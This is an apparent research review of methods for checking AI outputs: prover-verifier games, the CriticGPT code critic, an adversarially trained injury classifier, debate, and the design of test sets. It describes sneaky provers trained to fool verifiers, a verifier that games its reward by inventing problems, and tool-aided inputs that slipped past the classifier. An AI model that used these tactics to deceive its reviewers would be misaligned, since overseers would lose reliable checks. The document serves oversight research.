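The number of steps generally rose over five rounds. After round 0, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for the full 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The team also gave each verifier equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. In later rounds, the solution each verifier rated highest was correct more often.

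These gains held against attackers with different rewards from the one used in training, which is evidence that they transfer to new attacks, but all the attackers were versions of the same prover working on the same kind of problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a limit on false acceptance that holds for every possible prover and an average error over a set of tasks. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their game ends with a verifier that no prover can fool, but real networks may not reach that point. Their experiments show only that particular attackers failed within a fixed budget.

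A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The team suspects that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

A verifier can also do well by recognising the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the solution, because helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong. Under the main reward, a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. Under another reward that put correctness before persuasion, the two kinds stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

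### Forty-five seconds per solution

The team then tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check. It asked 75 people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each and collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

For comparison, the team trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the training rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, but the helpful prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the prover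 trained on correctness alone.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the "translator", turn the solution into something a verifier can check. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. It receives the true answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting flaws in these solutions in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten participants had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The main study did not repeat this test. It shows that the training made good work easier to check, but not that the training made people better at rejecting convincing errors.

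### Bugs that contractors planted

Unlike a verifier, which returns a score, a critic explains what is wrong so that a person can check the criticism. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those rankings with RLHF. They could agree on which critique was better much more easily because they knew where the bug was.

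Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

A person had already caught each of the natural bugs in this test. They were less severe and easier for people to find than the planted bugs, so the 63% is weak evidence about natural errors that people miss. A second test came closer to measuring those missed errors. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless"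 answers.

Most of these answers were not code, so some of what CriticGPT had learned carried over to other tasks. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The contractors also read its critique before rating the answers, and a persuasive false complaint could have lowered their rating.

False complaints were common. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did so more often than people alone but less often than CriticGPT alone. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, and the researchers could not improve one without worsening the other. They also found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

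Early versions of CriticGPT didn't significantly help people choose the correct one of two programs written for hard competition problems. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The critic usually couldn't find the remaining bugs either, as would be expected after selecting for errors that are hard to see.

### Injuries that a story filter missed

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* used contractors to search for failures in its story filter. They wrote injurious continuations until the classifier gave one a low enough score. Later, a tool helped them by highlighting the most influential words and suggesting replacements. The team added 1,492 examples written by hand, 12,514 paraphrases made with GPT-3 and 4,904 examples written with the tool.

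| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Safe text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training doubled the attackers' work but had no measurable effect on ordinary text, where failures were already too rare for a test of this size to show an improvement. The classifier achieved its low miss rate by rejecting anything it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This works for a story generator, which can generate another sentence, but a human researcher would soon get frustrated with a reviewer that rejected a quarter of good papers.

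A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the team's first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher had found a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier gave it only a 0.10% probability of injury. The sentence continued with a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, which the tool had helped choose because they lowered the score. The classifier had been trained on failures written by people, and it still missed this much stranger one.

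Redwood Research gave several reasons. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to an earlier throat-slitting, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could repeat the same tricks. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples, a shortcut like the one in the prover-verifier game.

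### Later critics and the problem of false alarms

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof verifier trained to match experts' scores. The verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the correct low score while reporting problems that did not exist. To prevent this, a second model checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score.

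*ExecuCritic* (2026) ties its critic to the results of running each program. This reduced the remaining failures in all seven bug categories the paper tracks, but the largest relative reductions were in errors that show up as soon as someone runs the code, such as a faulty import (34%) or a runtime crash (28%). The method needs a working test for every training problem, so it depends on true labels, as the prover-verifier game does.

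OpenAI has since put a code reviewer into everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present it as a check on code that people no longer have time to review thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and that OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to keep false alarms low.

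These figures suggest that developers find many of the comments useful. They can't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, because developers can only react to comments it made. The reviewer and the code generator are also part of the same model, which could be a weakness if Kirchner and colleagues' result for verifiers as large as the prover applies to code.

### Debate as an aid to the judge

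In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater therefore has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, which someone reading a single persuasive answer would have to find without help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser. People judged disputed factual claims more accurately after debates, and the improvement was largest (15.2%) among people with mainstream beliefs. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models given human personas.

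Showing people arguments for both sides does not always help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who answered difficult factual questions with a model's help were less accurate than the model alone, even when they saw an argument for each answer. They routinely deferred to the model, although they moved towards its answer less often when it was wrong.

The results for model judges also conflict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to help a weaker model label a stronger one's answers for training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, people improved after debates, but weaker models did not improve comparably in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. The studies used different tasks and gave judges different information,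 so both results could be right. The first paper also cites earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The main objection to all this training is that reviewers may learn to find only the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. One sign of this risk is that a probe caught deliberately sabotaged code but missed the errors made by Wen and colleagues' RLHF models.

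In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The team then compared how often the models noticed new planted errors with how often they noticed natural ones, which came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions.

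| Model and task | Noticed planted errors | Noticed natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In multiplication, when the team generated 10,000 planted versions of a step that a model had got wrong, at least one matched the model's own error exactly in more than 95% of cases. Planted and natural errors probably differ in where they occur. The model can recognise a planted error that lands on a step it would otherwise get right, but natural errors occur where the model would already accept the wrong step.

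These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing a chain of reasoning rather than reviewing someone else's work. A separate reviewer with different weaknesses might do better. The result still shows that a list covering nearly every type of error isn't enough if the errors appear in the wrong places.

Natural bugs also differ from planted ones in larger programs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent either to plant bugs or to add features, and kept the new features that accidentally broke existing tests. The accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the planted ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the planted ones. Training on accidental bugs gave a 2% better result on real software problems with about half as many examples. However, the model was trained to fix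 bugs rather than review code, and every bug had failed a test, so the study did not cover bugs that tests miss. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that errors injected into mathematical solutions tended to be simpler than those that arise in real reasoning.

There is also evidence that training on planted errors transfers to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both natural and planted bugs, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when no known bug was available. In *OS-Oracle* (2025), a critic of actions on computer screens learned more from 50,000 synthetic mistakes than from 50,000 mistakes labelled by a GPT model. Planted errors have certain labels, which can outweigh their artificiality.

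*Pigeonholing* (2026) trained models to ignore mistakes already in a conversation. Training on synthetic errors from one dataset also improved results on new datasets in subjects such as law and engineering. The training therefore transferred between subjects, but the task was to avoid being misled by an error, which is easier than finding one unprompted.

Planted errors seem useful for training reviewers, because training on them can help a reviewer catch more natural errors. They seem unreliable for testing, because a reviewer's score on planted errors may greatly overstate how many natural ones it will catch.

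### Dividing 1,000 test items

Suppose a developer can test a model that reviews AI-written patches on 1,000 patches known to be wrong. Assume for illustration that 95% of wrong patches in ordinary work look plausible and 5% strange. The reviewer approves 45% of the plausible ones, as Opus 5.5 did at high effort in Shen and colleagues' test, and 5% of the strange ones.

If the developer cares only about the overall false acceptance rate in ordinary work, a standard result in sampling gives the most precise split:

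```
number of items of a type  ∝  w √( p(1 − p) )
```

Here w is the type's share of all wrong patches and p is the rate at which the reviewer approves patches of that type. The formula assigns 977 items to plausible errors and 23 to strange inputs. Plausible errors get more because they are more common and because an approval rate near 50% takes more items to measure precisely.

That split assumes nobody is searching for the reviewer's weaknesses. If the reviewer rejected all 23 strange inputs, its true approval rate for inputs of that kind could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. With 200 strange inputs, the limit falls to 1.5%. The developer also needs plausible errors from a model trained to fool this reviewer, since ordinary errors can't show what happens under optimisation pressure. A better split would therefore be:

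| Test items | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible errors from ordinary work | 600 | False acceptance in routine use, to within about 4 points |
| Plausible errors from a model trained to fool the reviewer | 200 | The increase under optimisation pressure, if it is about 8 points or more |
| Strange inputs generated by an automated search | 200 | Whether inputs of this kind get through more than about 1.5% of the time |

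The margin of error for routine plausible errors widens only from about 3 points in the first split to about 4. The 600 ordinary errors should come from patches that passed an earlier review but that stricter tests or later use proved wrong. Using only bugs that reviewers had already caught would repeat the weakness in CriticGPT's test. Planted bugs can go into the training data instead. The developer also needs a separate set of correct patches to measure false alarms.

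Most of the 200 strange inputs would be better replaced with plausible errors when the reviewer is human, because people can usually see that nonsense is wrong. If the reviewer is a model whose score is used as a training reward with little or no KL penalty, the developer should test more strange inputs, since training may drift towards them. Strange inputs are also quick to add, because it doesn't take an expert to see that a page of junk characters doesn't fix a bug, whereas confirming that a plausible patch is wrong can take hours.
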